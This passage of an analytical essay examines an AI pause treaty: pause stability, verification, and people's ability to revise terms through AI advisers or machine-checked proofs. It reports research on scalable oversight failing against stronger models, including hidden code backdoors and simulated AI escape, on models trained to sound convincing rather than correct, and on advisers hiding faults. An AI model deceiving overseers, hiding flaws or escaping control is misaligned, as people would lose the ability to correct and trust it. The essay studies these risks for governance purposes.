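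But both governments would have to hold this belief, and each would have to know that the other did. A leader who privately thinks his engineers can control the system has good reason to sound frightened. Shared fear can also weaken the response to a breakout. When Gan used the scenario's 80% risk for a race, the leading side preferred to keep waiting after a breakout, so its threat to restart was not credible. The threat became credible only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race survivable enough, and at the usual monitoring cost the pause could then hold only until month 10.4.

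Katzke and Futerman were also optimistic about verification, because they expected a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Verification has worked in the past under those conditions. In Gan's model, companies use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, which seems closer to how AI companies now work. Inspectors would then have to know what a data centre was doing as well as where it was.

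### A pause that leaves China second

A pause also preserves any lead one side has when it begins. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development if China refuses a mutual deal. In an earlier commentary, they had explained that second place is so frightening because a war against an opponent with unassailable military AI "could mean annihilation".

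Some Chinese commentators already say that American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop both serve to contain China and preserve US dominance, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. This is partly a negotiating position, but a government could sincerely believe it, and a lock that held China six months behind would confirm it.

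In Gan's model, an unequal deal shortens a pause. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over the outcome of an open race. If the leader expects 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out, so the last month of the pause falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60%, it falls to 2.9. A threat might make China sign such a deal, but China would still be tempted to cheat afterwards.

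The leader could instead let its rival catch up. Plan A would do this by making AI research public, so that dozens of companies around the world could reach the frontier. This might persuade China to sign, but it would give both sides less time to respond to a breakout. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for a pause to hold at Gan's usual monitoring cost. If the two are also equal in capability, a pause can begin only if a breakout needs a lead of at least 6.89 months to be decisive. If it needs a lead of 12 months, the pause could last until month 12.4.

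Cheaper monitoring could allow a more equal deal. If monitoring cost half as much as usual, the response window would need to be only 3.45 months, so a pause could at least begin between a leader and a follower with equal computing power. But the United States would then have to give up much of its lead before either side knew whether monitoring would stay cheap enough for the pause to last.

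## Whether people can use a right to revise terms they cannot follow

A parliament may have the right to suspend an AI treaty and never manage to use it, even when the treaty is doing harm. To use such a right, people have to notice that something is wrong, understand the terms well enough to know what to change, have time to change them, and have the power to enforce the change.

If each of the four conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold together only 41% of the time. In the earlier example, the right to lift a mistaken pause raised the pause's value from 1.2 to 2.4. If people manage to use that right only 41% of the time, the pause's value is about 1.7.

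A right to revise that honest people cannot use still reduces trust in a treaty, because a government that wants to race can announce that it is leaving without finding a fault in the terms or even reading them. Long and complicated terms therefore hinder people who want to correct a treaty much more than people who want to escape it.

### Noticing a mistake

If the chips block a weather model by mistake, its owner will complain the same day. But if they fail to block a forbidden training run, the only people who know want to keep it quiet. People may also fail to notice that a limit is holding back medical research, because nobody can identify the patients who would have been cured by a model that was never built.

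The parties could have officials review the enforcer's decisions, but it is hard to stay alert when checking a machine that is nearly always right. Suppose, as before, that the enforcer makes one mistake in 100,000 decisions. An official who checks 100 decisions a day will encounter a mistake about once every 1,000 working days, or four years. By then she may be approving everything out of habit.

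Researchers call excessive reliance on a machine's advice *automation bias*. The opposite is *algorithm aversion*, in which people become more cautious about trusting an algorithm as the stakes rise. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in a national security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If inspectors behave the same way, a short course on AI could make them more trusting without making them better at catching errors. They might still be more careful about an order to shut down a data centre than about a routine permit.

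Asking the enforcer to explain itself may not help. *Treaty-Following AI* cites research in which training on human approval made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the task. An official could therefore be more confident after reading an explanation without being better informed. Some newer designs also reason in strings of numbers instead of words, so she would be unable to read their reasoning.

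The parties could keep an official alert by planting mistakes. If one decision in every 200 were a deliberate error, the official would see one every two days, and the parties would learn what share she catches. They would learn less about how likely she is to catch a kind of mistake nobody had thought to plant.

### Understanding the terms

AI agents can apply a treaty much longer than any person could read. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, the longest text a model could take in at once had been growing about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023, so an agent might consult a long treaty, and even much of international law, while it works. Negotiators would then have little reason to keep a treaty short and could settle each dispute by adding another exception.

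Someone who reads 250 pages a day needs 400 working days to read a 100,000-page treaty. A team of 400 could finish in a day, but each member would know only a four-hundredth of it. Many faults come from two provisions that clash, and if the two are far apart, probably nobody has read both. For two pages picked at random, the chance that the same person read both is about 1 in 400.

People could instead ask an AI system they trust to check a more capable one that they don't. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well this works. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven. From the results they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in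 general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful flaw hidden in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would get 50% in Debate, so 51.7% is almost no oversight. These figures are for the best use of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

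The estimates are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results, and in Backdoor Code even the strongest models beat the weakest overseers only about half the time. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, and wrote that many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. The overseers were all AI models, so people might do better or worse.

The differences between the games are probably more informative than the exact rates. In Debate, judges did better as they became more capable, but debaters gained nothing from extra ability. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the side hiding the flaw more than the side looking for it. Searching 100,000 pages for a harmful provision resembles Backdoor Code more than Debate, so it is likely to get harder as the systems that draft provisions improve. Having two systems argue over one provision in front of a well-prepared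 judge looks more promising, as long as the systems don't collude.

### Having enough time

Under the four months' notice that Finke proposed, one reader could read roughly a fifth of the treaty in the 87 or so working days available. Even twelve months would not be enough to finish it. If the rules in the chips expire every three months, she can read about 16,000 pages before the next set arrives. If more than that changes each time, she falls further behind every quarter.

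People who cannot follow the terms could suspend them first and read them later. That is reasonable for an override that releases one blocked weather model, but suspending the whole pause would let the race resume. The parties could instead delay new rules by a month for every 5,000 pages of changes, which would give people time to read the changes and drafters a reason to keep them short. However, the parties may sometimes need to tighten monitoring faster than that. They could exempt monitoring from the delay, but monitoring changes expose the most secrets and would then get the least scrutiny.

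Haste matters more when people have to approve new terms repeatedly. Engels and colleagues proposed measuring a *control half-life*, the time until the chance that people are still in control falls to one half. Suppose people approve new terms every three months, and each approval has a chance *p* of letting through a change that permanently ends their control. After *n* approvals, the chance that they are still in control is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the half-life is about 69 approvals, or 17 years. If *p* is 10%, it is about 20 months.

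### Having the power to make a change stick

Even if people notice a fault, understand it and vote in time to correct it, the officials and engineers who run the enforcer still have to carry out the decision. Governments have listened to their people partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose this kind of influence little by little, without a sudden advance in AI or any system seizing power. People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions cannot run without them. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at one job after another, companies and governments will replace them for ordinary commercial and political reasons, and those that hold back will tend to be outcompeted. Each replacement leaves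 institutions with less need to keep people content. Kulveit and colleagues thought the process could end in an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future.

In a simple example, a government would lose 10 by accepting a vote to change the treaty and 60 from a general strike if it rejected the vote, so it accepts. Once machines do most of the work, it would lose only 5 from the same strike, so it can ignore the vote even though the treaty is unchanged. This is Powell's commitment problem in another setting, because a promise to obey the voters is hard to believe if they are about to lose the means to punish a breach.

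*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this scenario and in a similar one by Kasirzadeh, pointing out that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The objection carries some weight here because a pause interrupts that advance. If the pause holds, AI may never become good enough to replace people at every job. But a limit on training new models doesn't stop a ministry from replacing its staff with the models it already has.

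One can also doubt that a government will stop listening to its people if it doesn't need them. Many governments that live on oil revenue are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive the loss of some of the government's dependence on its people that supported them. But Norway still needs people to staff its police and army, so it doesn't show how a state that needed almost nobody would behave. If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, people should settle who holds the keys to the chips while governments still depend on them.

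### Trusted AI advisers

Each parliament could have an AI adviser that reads the whole treaty, watches the enforcer and explains in plain language what deserves attention. Legislators might then learn in an hour what would take a reader 400 days to find out. This is the most natural answer, and people will probably use such advisers whatever the treaty provides.

It is hard to know when the adviser is wrong. AI models tend to give answers that match what their users already believe. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that rival states' agents could therefore read the same treaty in opposite ways, each convenient for its own government. Advisers also miss errors. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which AI models wrote specifications, which state exactly what a program should do, and AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. A second adviser would help only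 if it didn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

The parties could test an adviser by planting 100 known faults in a copy of the treaty. If the adviser finds 90 of them and 45 real ones, it probably finds nine in ten faults. The treaty would then have about 50 real faults, and the adviser would have missed about five. This estimate is reliable only if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. The test also would not expose an adviser that reported everything except the one fault it had a reason to hide.

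*Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which models could not yet reliably find "legal zero-days", hidden weaknesses in a body of law. Models have improved since 2025, but so have the tools available to people looking for loopholes. Advisers also do little for voters who lack power, because a government that can ignore its voters can also ignore their advisers.

### Short core terms that override the detail

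The parties could write about ten pages of plain-language terms that any voter could read in an evening, and agree that these prevail over everything else in the agreement. The terms might require both governments to approve training runs above the limit, end the pause after five years unless both parliaments renew it, and prevent any detailed rule from changing either of these provisions.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour for software written by AI agents. As changes become more frequent, each one has to take less effort to govern, or people will start skipping the checks. Machines should therefore do the mechanical checks, while accountable people have the final say on anything that changes a decision or a contract. The method works because such changes are rare. If a treaty's rules changed 10,000 times a year but only ten changes affected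 the core terms, a committee could spend 25 working days on each of those ten.

Someone has to pick out those ten changes. If agents do it and mistake one in ten for a routine change, the committee misses one change to the core terms every year. A software team can often recover by restoring the previous version, but a state may not be able to if its rival has already used the change to unlock its chips.

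Short terms also have to be general. Suppose the core terms forbid the enforcer from obstructing medical research, and A proposes a training run that would design vaccines but also produce a much more capable general model. Someone must decide whether the run is medical research. Defining medical research in detail would make the terms long again, but defining it loosely would give A the kind of way out that Schelling warned about.

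An AI enforcer might also let its own past decisions outweigh the core terms. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a simulated war crimes appeal in which precedent strongly influenced the older model GPT-4o but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Law students had responded in the same way, but professional judges had not. If an enforcer gave precedent this much weight, the core terms could gradually stop meaning what voters thought they meant. The parties could tell the enforcer to disregard precedent when applying the core terms, but its decisions would then be harder to predict.

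### Machine-checked proofs

People could rely on terms they had never read if they had proof that the terms had the properties they cared about. In *formal verification*, someone states a property of a program in mathematical language, and another program, called a proof checker, confirms that each step of a proof that the property holds is valid. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that an unreliable AI system can safely write the proof because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the system has to try again. The checker is a small piece of code that people have verified separately, so it is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof.

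Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks and, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), produced 180 million lines of proof. A person reading 250 pages a day, at 50 lines a page, for 250 days a year would need about 58 years to read them, but nobody has to, because the checker has already checked every line.

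Claude's proofs are quite narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries. Given any input under 64 megabytes, each program finishes normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own checks. This holds for a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one task at a time. The libraries may still have other bugs.

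A narrow guarantee could be very valuable in a treaty. The parties might prove that whenever both governments sign an order to suspend the limit, the software in the chips carries it out within a day, whatever the other rules require. No provision on page 70,000 could then remove that right unnoticed. After every amendment, a machine could rerun the proofs and report which properties no longer held, so people could change one rule without rereading the rest.

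But somebody has to translate the treaty into mathematics, and a mistake there can make a valid proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus described an AI system that had to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system added the assumption that *x* is a whole number. No whole number makes 3^*x* equal to 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, the parties might prove that the chips unlock whenever five keyholders sign on the same day, while another rule prevents all five from ever doing so.

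Mistakes like this are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cited, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics passed the computer's checks for form, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software that scored close to 100% for correct form and about 46% for matching the software. Treaties are probably harder to translate than mathematics or software, because negotiators sometimes choose ambiguous words on purpose.

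People therefore still have to read the definitions and the statements of what the proofs establish. These are much shorter than the treaty or the proofs, but they can be slow to read. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this part was harder to write than the proofs, and that the engineers spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them. The engineers were experts working on their own project, but officials from two rival governments would also have to agree on every definition, and each side would suspect the other of hiding something in it.

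The proofs also depend on assumptions. Ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a widely used data compression program, and proved it correct. But *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes) describes bugs in a part that no theorem covered and in the underlying software, which the proofs had assumed to be sound. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and always state which properties they have proved and what they have assumed. A treaty's proofs would have to assume, among other things, that the chips match their design and that nobody has built chips without the lock.

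Even if the translation is faithful and the assumptions are sound, the parties may have chosen the wrong property to prove. Keles compared software to a car, where the engine has a well-defined job but no formula defines a good seat. A treaty to pause AI has both kinds of terms. The parties could prove that the chips block every training run above the limit, but not that the limit is low enough to be safe or high enough to allow the medicines people need. People would have to learn that from the treaty's effects, which are often very hard to notice.
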